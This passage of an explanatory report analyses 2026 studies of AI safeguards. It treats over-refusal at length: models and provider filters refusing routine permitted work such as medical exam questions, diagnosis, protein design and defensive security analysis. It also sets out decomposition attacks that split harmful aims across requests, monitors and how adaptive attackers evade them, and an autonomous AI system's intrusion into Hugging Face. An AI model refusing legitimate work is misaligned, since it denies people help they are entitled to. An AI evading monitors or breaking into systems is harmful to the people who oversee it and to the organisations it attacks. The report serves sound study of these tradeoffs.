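Raising the cap on refusals of matched benign requests helped substantially only when the defence's settings suited the tasks. On the similar tasks, raising the cap from 0.25% to 10% reduced attack success against the best deployable defence from 99% to 68%. On the new families, the same change reduced it only from 100% to 99%, because the settings chosen in advance did not carry over. When Sun and colleagues chose the settings with hindsight, attack success against the best defence was 96% at a 1% cap and 60% at a 10% cap. To stop every attack on the new families, a deployable defence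 had to refuse at least 65% of matched benign requests, compared with 25.5% for the defender with exact knowledge. Better recognition of requests could therefore remove much of the loss of usefulness, but not all of it.

Most of the defences could distinguish requests for the protected operations from unrelated traffic, but they were much worse at distinguishing attackers from benign users who wanted the same operations. Across 1,381 settings on the new families, the median defence refused attackers' requests only 3% more often, in relative terms, than matched benign ones.

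In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for a protected operation, so refusing 25.5% of those would affect fewer than two in every 10,000 benign requests. A company might accept that many refusals to stop every attack, although programmers who need protected operations would have about a quarter of their requests for them refused.

### How far do these results reach?

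The experiment tests a mechanism and does not measure what happens on a real service. Its tasks are synthetic and all involve programming, and a language model wrote the benign requests. Sun and colleagues had no data on how real users group their requests or share answers, because public collections of conversations do not record this. They also selected tasks with at least ten benign requests for every operation. This excludes tasks that a company could stop with little loss to benign users, by withholding an operation that few of them request.

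The result also assumes role exchangeability. The experiment ensures this by rotating the attacker's role, but real attackers may be careless or differ from benign users in ways a company can observe. Like the argument about a single request, the result concerns what a company can guarantee against attackers who leave no such clues.

The tests of deployable defences have a further weakness, which is that four of the defences passed only the first 400 characters of a request to a language model. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters of introductory text, followed by a long description of the setting, so the model almost never received what the user was asking for. That model was also small, with 2 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues showed that deleting the introductory material removed the apparent differences between attack and benign requests, but did not rerun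 the whole comparison with longer inputs or a stronger model. The poor results for these four designs are therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded company could achieve. The result for exact knowledge does not have this problem, because that defender did not depend on a language model.

### Why do other studies report success?

Several 2026 studies found that stateful monitoring works well. They differ from Sun and colleagues' work mainly in what the monitor can access and what the benign users ask for.

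Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones. When a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. Most requests never reach this last step, so the monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

In a test with ten times as many benign conversations as attack conversations, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. With a hundred times as many benign conversations as attack conversations, it had to refuse something in 4.3% of benign conversations to catch 85% of attacks. A monitor that judged each conversation separately had to refuse something in 9.0% to catch the same share, so tracking requests over time cut the number of benign conversations with a refusal by about half.

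The benign conversations came from ordinary programming and web-browsing records. Few of those users would have wanted the same answers as the attackers, who were attempting security exercises that the test policy prohibited. Similarity between requests is a useful clue in such traffic, but much less so when benign users make the same requests as attackers. Brown and colleagues also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request, even if the attacker succeeded on a second attempt. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as stopped only if the attacker never obtained a necessary operation. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

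In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reported an even smaller loss of usefulness with a defence that uses no account information. They trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their wording has little in common. TwinGate intercepted at least one request in over 76% of malicious tasks and refused fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In a live test, it reduced attack success from 99% to 9%, and to 18% against the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

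Their benign requests came from general collections of instructions and did not match the attackers' requests in function. A later study by the same lead author added benign requests that did match, and an adapted version of TwinGate then blocked nothing at settings that met both caps. Settings that met only the cap on matched requests refused 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The adapted version initially cut off most of the text of each request, but fixing this did not produce a usable setting.

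An attack is easier to detect when all of it takes place in one conversation. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor called TurnGate to examine the conversation so far and the model's draft reply. It tries to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. The draft matters because questions that are safe to answer in general terms can become dangerous if the reply supplies the missing detail.

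The test conversations for TurnGate covered chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign ones used the same technical vocabulary as the attacks but had safe aims. TurnGate missed 17.7% of harmful conversations and blocked 16.6% of benign ones. Versions trained and tested on a single subject blocked fewer benign conversations, 2.6% in chemistry and 7.1% in cybersecurity, so some of the wrongful blocking was avoidable. Attackers who adapted to TurnGate's decisions succeeded 26% of the time with the fewest attempts allowed and just under 68% with the most.

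TurnGate's main advantage is that it does not have to work out who is pooling the answers, because they all appear in one conversation. Sun and colleagues accept that monitors can work under this condition. TurnGate can also look for a difference in content, because the benign conversations never add up to a dangerous capability. That difference would not protect a researcher who legitimately needed the complete answer from being wrongly refused.

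*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks spread over separate conversations. Its defence searches a bank of past questions for ones that may serve the same hidden aim as a new question, then has a language model judge them together. With five retrieved questions, an 8-billion-parameter judge identified 74% of the questions that belonged to harmful aims. This rose only to 77% when the researchers supplied five questions that did share the same aim, so most of the errors came from judging the questions rather than finding them.

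This defence also worked less well when different people asked similar things. In a bank with 50,000 real user questions, the top search result shared the original question's aim 96% of the time. Adding five similar questions with different aims for each test question reduced this to 77%, while adding questions from 24 other tasks reduced it only to 91%. The difficulty came mainly from closely similar questions rather than the volume of traffic, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' emphasis on matched requests.

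Liao and colleagues assume that the company can keep and search everyone's past questions. They acknowledge that questions spread across providers or anonymous sessions would leave gaps, and they present the method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence. Storing less would be difficult. *Magnet* (2026), which describes a monitor that tracks the capabilities a user has accumulated, argues that no principled rule can determine in advance which harmless-looking piece the company must keep. Tracking may let a company refuse fewer benign users, but it requires the company to retain sensitive records about all its users.

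## What do safeguards cost in biology and medicine?

The theorems describe a leakage cap that no commercial system enforces, and the experiments on divided-up attacks used synthetic programming tasks. In 2026 several research groups measured how often commercial models refuse real biological and medical work. Their results show how much existing safeguards reduce usefulness, and a cap may reduce it more or less.

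Biology is a hard case because medicine often depends on dangerous materials and methods. As Anthropic points out, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Someone making a weapon would need to grow it too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that predicting how a pathogen will evolve helps people prepare for outbreaks but could also reveal blind spots in the human immune system. Toxicology has the same problem, since a team developing an antivenom needs to know in detail how the venom works.

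### Routine research and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional "red-team" tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One red-team task was to plan the production of an unnamed protein that could be identified as toxic only from the attached file.

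Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models, six of them under two different agent programs, for a total of 16 configurations, and ran every task three times in each. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

The design of the tasks explains part of that gap. The specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, whereas the routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". A filter that reacts to vocabulary will do badly on such a test. Configurations that refused more of the red-team tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. The filters also did not use information in the attached files, so some of the lost routine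 work was probably avoidable.

The study also distinguished model refusals, in which the model itself declines, from API refusals, in which a filter run by the provider blocks the request, often before the model starts work on it. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.) Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

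Wintermute and colleagues then told the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning about the biology helps. However, under one of the agent programs, GPT-5.5 now declined 20% of the routine tasks itself, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. On these figures, the new instruction increased refusals of routine tasks more than refusals of hazardous ones, although the filters left few decisions to compare.

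A refusal can be especially disruptive for someone using an agent, because one blocked step may end the whole task. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of steps, independently of each other, and any block ended the task, an agent would complete 36% of 20-step tasks. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle says that using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 was a daily frustration.

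Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal agent might refuse some of these routine tasks, depending on how strict its developer wants to be. They add only that a developer who wanted those refusals would be applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the research.

### Who should get an answer?

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by who should receive an answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and approved each one by consensus after three rounds of review.

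| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | No one, apart from vetted safety testers | Getting around controls on dangerous pathogens |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers | General methods of virus engineering |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone | Ordinary biology, and basic questions about risky topics |

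Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. They measured the share of prompts each model refused in the first two sets and the share it answered in the third, harmless set. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts these two models refused were about subjects close to the dangerous ones.

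Making a model safer did not always make it answer fewer harmless prompts. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first two sets had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all of its refusals in July came from a provider's filter, compared with none in May. A provider's filter can therefore add protection without the broad losses that Wintermute and colleagues found. SecureBio, where the BioTIER team works, concludes that the tradeoff is "real but bounded".

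That conclusion leaves out verified researchers, who are also benign users. BioTIER recommends that they get answers to the prompts in the second set, but it counts refusals of those prompts as correct because it tests models as the general public would use them. Its scores imply a minimum share of these answers that researchers would lose. Even if Gemini refused all 249 prompts in the first set, it must have refused at least 29% of the prompts meant for researchers to reach 73.5% overall. By the same arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 90% of them. The tradeoff looks mild partly because BioTIER counts the most contested refusals as gains in safety.

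The protection was also incomplete. One topic in the first set accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. Anyone a cautious model refused could also turn to DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether those answers were accurate, so they say their results measure refusal policy, not how much a model would help an attacker.

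Their scoring also doesn't measure how useful partial answers are. If a model gave general information instead of the specific substance requested, the graders recorded a refusal. A general explanation might have satisfied some users who asked about a harmless topic and given attackers some help with a dangerous one.

### Does refusing more often mean refusing better?

A model can score well on dangerous prompts simply by refusing nearly everything. To expose this, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three prompts about designing and analysing proteins. The three prompts in a set describe the same task but name different targets:

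- **Benign:** a human protein with no known biosecurity concern.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

Weidener and colleagues ran each prompt five times on 19 models and used other AI models to classify the replies. They then scored each model with Youden's J, a standard index of how well a test separates two groups:

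J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 dual-use prompts and 85 of 100 benign ones. Its J is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Another refuses 70 dual-use prompts and 5 benign ones, so its J is 0.65. The first model refuses far more prompts but hardly distinguishes the two groups. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

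The table shows five of the models. Overall refusals include refusals of the borderline prompts. In the last column, 15 openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones.

| Model | Overall refusals | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | J with openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
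| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts of all 19 models, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as many prompts and had the highest J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, and it could not improve on dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. They did not test jailbreaks, however, so Opus 4.7 may resist disguised requests better than Opus 4.6.

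J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts, which equals the share of benign prompts answered minus the share of dual-use prompts answered. For any policy, this difference cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups of prompts, so Grok's score shows that the distance is at least 0.787. Such a large distance is unsurprising, since each prompt names its target. It also means that most of Opus 4.7's refusals of benign prompts were avoidable on this test, because the wording alone was enough to distinguish a human protein from a toxin.

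The index is less useful for judging refusals of dual-use prompts, because these describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, much like the antivenom task in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. A model can therefore raise its J by refusing to help people who work on treatments. The ranking changes when J is calculated with the 15 openly harmful prompts, which mention no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helped with most of the dual-use research, rises from 0.132 to 0.922, the second-highest score. Whether it is a poor model or an excellent one depends on whether people who study toxins should get help without proving who they are, which no index can determine.

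Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER but only about 23% of those in *RefusalBench*. Many BioTIER prompts are short conceptual questions, whereas *RefusalBench* prompts mostly ask for working designs and procedures. Even within *RefusalBench*, the four Claude models together refused 10% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. A student or a protein engineer would therefore learn little from a single false refusal rate for biology.

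### Claude Fable 5 and medical questions

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. The system was meant to pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says the broad block let it release the model to everyone else weeks or months earlier than if it had perfected the safeguards first. At launch, safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure included people who never asked about biology.

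*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) measured the effect of safeguards on medical questions by giving the model 6,845 questions from eight standard tests and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28%. The table shows the results for the four text-only tests.

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's score, with refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5's score when it answered | Opus 4.8's score |
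|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis correct) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

On the tests with images, Fable 5 refused 41.5% of questions about tissue samples, 8% of questions from specialist exams, and none of the questions in two radiology sets. On the text tests, the two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost no questions.

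The refusals made the model look less capable than it was. Fable 5 missed 258 questions on the licensing exam, counting refusals as misses, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. First-stage questions, which cover basic sciences such as anatomy and pharmacology, made up 92% of its refusals on the exam but 45% of the questions it answered.

In the rare-disease test, the model had to name the ten most likely diagnoses for each list of symptoms. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that their prompt, which described the model as a system assisting a specialist, might have triggered the safeguards. They repeated the 1,115 refused questions in plainer words, and Fable 5 still refused 91% of them. It refused nearly all the cases from a collection of inherited metabolic disorders, but only about half of those from a collection in which many of the answered cases were autoimmune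 diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the counts match the repeated test. The researchers could not explain the pattern. In one collection, Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third.

How much a blocked user loses depends on whether another model answers instead. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would do so, but Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the API, found no sign of this. Every refused request came back labelled as Fable 5, and many of the replies were empty. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused licensing questions as accurately as it answered the whole exam, the combined score would have been about 96%, compared with 79.7% without its answers. A medical student would thus have lost very little by being diverted to Opus 4.8, whereas a block with no replacement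 lost almost a fifth of the answers.

Okonkwo and colleagues asked most questions only once and could not see inside the system, so they established what Fable 5 refused but not why. Exam questions also differ from what patients and doctors type. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports more direct evidence of the inconvenience, including complaints that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and stopped some sessions mid-task.

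On 7 August Anthropic announced the revision that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its testing. Before retraining the classifier, its staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the rules for which biology requests to block, describing harmless uses in more detail. Users could now expect help with laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons and many clinical tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

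Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. It is unclear whether this was a further cut or a repeat of the August figure. Fable 5.1 could still divert biology requests to Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.2 then cut diversions by 40%. If Fable 5.1 had kept the August level, 100 diversions at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and 9 in November. A second cut in September would make the November figure much lower. For biomedical organisations that want fewer restrictions, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) points to a verification programme for Mythos 5.2.

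### How much of the loss was unavoidable?

If protection stayed the same in August, at least 85% of the diversions at launch were avoidable, because a better classifier removed them without any new information about users. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement does not include the figures needed to check whether protection stayed the same, such as the share of these requests caught before and after the change, or results from attempts to get past the classifier.

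A company can reduce false refusals by making its classifier more accurate, which moves the system closer to the best achievable tradeoff between safety and usefulness, or by reducing the safety margin, which may give up some protection. Anthropic describes doing both.

The medical tests are independent evidence that much of the original loss was avoidable. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, both available to attackers, answered nearly all the licensing questions that Fable 5 refused, so those refusals could have prevented very little leakage. Refusing to rank diagnoses from a list of symptoms could also have prevented very little, unless Fable 5's greater skill at diagnosis would somehow help someone build a weapon.

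Anthropic says that the revised classifier still has a safety margin and still blocks some very low-risk requests, so part of the other 15% is avoidable too. But a formal leakage cap could require more refusals than Fable 5 made after August. The classifier is meant to recognise requests in dangerous fields, whereas an inferential adversary would ask about the basic biology that Anthropic has reopened and combine the answers. Nobody has published a limit on what such an adversary could learn from Fable 5, so nobody knows how many of the restored answers a cap would allow.

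The three benchmarks cannot establish that limit. Their dangerous prompts contain the hazard, openly or in an attached file, and none of the tests simulates an attacker who gathers harmless answers over many requests. They also record whether a model answered, but don't measure how much the answer would help an attacker develop a working method. The unavoidable loss should be greatest where researchers and attackers need the same details, as with the 149 BioTIER prompts meant for verified researchers.

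## What does withholding offensive security knowledge cost defenders?

Many security specialists have to attack a system to protect it, whereas few biologists need to build a weapon to do their work. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains why specialists need to attack. A suspected flaw in a program may be impossible to reach in practice, or may appear only in a rare configuration, and it is very hard to tell without trying to reproduce it. Specialists therefore build a controlled attack, use the result to decide how urgent the repair is, and run the attack again afterwards to check whether the repair works. The same attack would succeed against anyone who has not yet installed the repair.

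Other defensive jobs also require knowing how attacks work. Malware analysts take malicious programs apart to learn what they do. Hardening a system, which means removing weaknesses from its settings, requires knowing which settings attackers exploit. Incident responders have to interpret the commands an intruder typed. *CyberDualEval* points out that defenders also have more to find, because they must fix every serious weakness while an attacker may need only one.

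### Refusals in a student competition

Campbell and colleagues measured how often AI models refuse this kind of work, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the prompts while under attack, and all of them had permission for what they were doing. The models refused 291 of the prompts.

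| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |
| With an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

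Models refused prompts with offensive terms nearly three times as often as other prompts, but only about 5% of prompts contained one. Roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved prompts with none of the 11 terms on the researchers' list, so those terms can't explain most refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only offensive terms and statements of authorisation did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Prompts with offensive terms may also have asked for riskier help, which would explain part of the gap in refusal rates.

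Models more often refused students who said they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. When such prompts also contained an offensive term, models refused 50% of them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust these statements because attackers make them too. But anyone can leave the statement out, so treating it as suspicious penalises honest users and hardly hinders attackers. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove it, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may be chance, since a model may answer a prompt on the second attempt after refusing it on the first, and the paper reports no test of resubmitting the prompts unchanged.

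The refusal counts come from software that searched for phrases typical of refusals. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses, half of which the software had labelled as refusals. They judged 35% to be refusals and agreed with the software in 80% of cases, which means that 65 of the 100 labelled refusals were real and the software missed five among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but if the sample was representative, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the full dataset. About 190 of the 291 labelled refusals would be real, and the software would have missed about 105 among the remaining 2,099 responses. The total would be about 295, close to the 291 reported, although an estimate based on five missed refusals is rough.

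The comparisons between tasks are less reliable. One phrase counted as a refusal was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain, so the figure of 34.3% for malware analysis may be too high.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so we can infer little from these rates about the models that defenders use now. The paper describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but gives no result, so it is also unclear whether the refusals led to worse defence.

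A more basic limitation is that Campbell and colleagues tested no requests from attackers. A model that refused 12.2% of defenders' requests might have refused 95% of attackers' requests or only 15%, and without that number its tradeoff between safety and utility can't be measured. The number matters because some defenders' requests would also help attackers. In one refused prompt, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had a legitimate purpose, training the team, but the program would have been just as useful to an intruder.

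### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Its actions left a record of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted AI agents to turn this record into a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

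The responders first tried leading models hosted by AI companies. The record was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

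Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company has a stake in the matter, since its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has built the business around open-source AI and has opposed restrictions on it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

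Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the blocked requests. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says that the switch delayed the response and argues that most organisations lack the expertise to have switched at all. They would have needed days of work by hand instead of hours of automated analysis.

Much of this loss was probably avoidable. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so refusing to analyse the record did little to limit what attackers could learn. The responders also wanted different information from what an attacker would want, since a victim can use a list of compromised credentials to change them, but the intruder already has them. Defenders' and attackers' needs overlap more when a responder needs to know how a captured exploit works, because another attacker could submit the same code and reuse the explanation.

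A lab exercise at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, also suggests that some refusals are mistakes. According to TechTarget, staff asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known Windows flaw, and many models refused when the request named the flaw. When staff described the same investigation as unusual behaviour by a server, most models completed it, though one refused every version. This is one company's anecdote, and attackers can reword their requests too.

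### Measuring both kinds of error

*CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, measures how often models refuse safe requests and how often they help with risky ones. Its researchers collected 430 programs with known flaws and made three separate requests about each. They asked an AI agent to:

- find and explain a flaw
- write a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real
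- write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking control of the program.

Proofs of concept vary in how dangerous they are. One may only crash the program, while another may become a working attack with only a changed file name. Three security experts rated each on a four-level scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do. The main analysis treats the two levels that leave the most work as safe and the other two as risky.

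The researchers tested seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and three open-weight ones. Five of the closed models never helped with a risky request: Claude Opus 5.5 and every GPT model tested except GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many requests each of them accepted.

| Request | Number | Counted as | Accepted by each of the five strictest models |
|---|---|---|---|
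| Explain a flaw | 430 | Safe | 221 to 425 |
| Write a lower-risk proof of concept | 157 | Safe | 0 |
| Write a higher-risk proof of concept | 273 | Risky | 0 |
| Write an exploit | 430 | Risky | 0 |

These models therefore refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. GPT-6 Astra accepted all but five of the requests to explain a flaw, while Opus 5.5 refused nearly half, even though explaining flaws is a routine part of a security audit.

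*CyberDualEval* scores models with the same index that Weidener and colleagues used for protein research, the share of safe requests accepted minus the share of risky requests accepted. A rule that accepts every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score 0.733. No model matched that score, though GPT-6 Astra came closest at 0.724, so no model gained anything by judging how dangerous each proof of concept was. The older Opus 4.8 judged badly, refusing 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

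To test the experts' risk ratings, the researchers gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked them to write exploits. Proofs of concept rated at the highest level raised one model's success from 15 of 27 tasks to 26. The help increased most clearly between the second and third levels, so refusing to provide the lower-risk proofs of concept probably prevented little misuse.

A perfect classifier might still be out of reach. Two experts rating the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time. If experts disagree that often, a company that wants to stop nearly every risky proof of concept will also have to refuse some safe ones.

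Even explanations that count as safe may help an attacker later. In a smaller test with 50 of the programs, when GPT-5.6 Terra could keep its earlier analysis and proof of concept, its average number of steps for the exploit fell from 15.2 to 5.3, and its success on risky requests rose by six percentage points. The test ran only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A leakage cap would still have to count help given in the earlier stages, whereas *CyberDualEval* scores each request separately.

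Refusals can come too late to prevent leakage. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, or units of text, before a safeguard stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. A late refusal can interrupt a defender's work and still give an attacker what they wanted. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, almost always refused immediately.

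As in the biology tests, most refusals came from the provider's filters rather than the model. For closed models, the share was 99.5%. Explaining the purpose of the work did not reliably help. The researchers added one of four introductions to requests about the 50 programs, presenting the user as a student, a member of a security team, a hired tester or someone running a benchmark. Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without an introduction and between 37% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, refusing 54.5% of risky requests without an introduction and 20.8% with one of the four. The other three models changed little.

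Of the three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, and the other two refused five and ten. The researchers could automatically check results for about a third of the requests. On these, the three models succeeded at 62% to 68% of safe requests and 59% to 64% of risky ones.

These figures probably understate what defenders lose, because *CyberDualEval* counts every request for an exploit as one that a model should refuse, even though the specialists Anley describes need exploits to judge flaws and test repairs. *BioTIER* similarly counted refusals of verified researchers' questions as correct. *CyberDualEval* also ran each request only once per model and did not simulate attackers who jailbreak a model or spread their questions over many accounts.

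### Removing knowledge from the model

A company that releases a model's weights cannot rely on filters, so the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit its model's skills. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting flaws as general training increased. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

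Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

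The removal lowered the share of tasks that the model completed from 90.5% to 81%, but left it far more capable of attacks than its predecessor, which completed 33%. The ability to exploit flaws evidently comes largely from general programming skill, so removing enough material to bring the score back to 33% might have made the model worse at ordinary programming too.

Neither Constantin nor Maier reports a comparison of the two versions on defensive work, such as analysing malware or repairing flaws. A loss is likely, because Moonshot removed security material in general and defenders use the same knowledge. The loss could be anywhere from negligible to larger than the loss on attacks. Constantin reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Opus 5.5, but without a score for the other version, this does not show how much the removal reduced performance.

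Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from every user, whereas a company can lift a refusal filter for specific users, such as a hospital's incident responders. The responders could train the model further on security material to make up for the missing knowledge, but an attacker could do the same.

### Do restrictions favour attackers?

Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers. Attackers can choose a model without safeguards or remove them, while a company's defenders usually have to use the restricted models it has approved. Bianco goes further, writing that attackers have no need to jailbreak anything when models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 seldom refuse. He adds that better reasoning once made the restrictions on closed models worth tolerating, but open-weight models have closed most of that gap.

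This argument holds only if open-weight models are good enough at the task in question, attackers use them, and defenders cannot use them.

The intruder example shows how these conditions interact. The intruder starts with a 25% chance of picking the right method, and a full answer from a closed model would raise it to 85%. The table shows what a refusal changes if an open-weight model can also help. For simplicity, it assumes the responder starts with the same 25% chance and gains as much from each answer.

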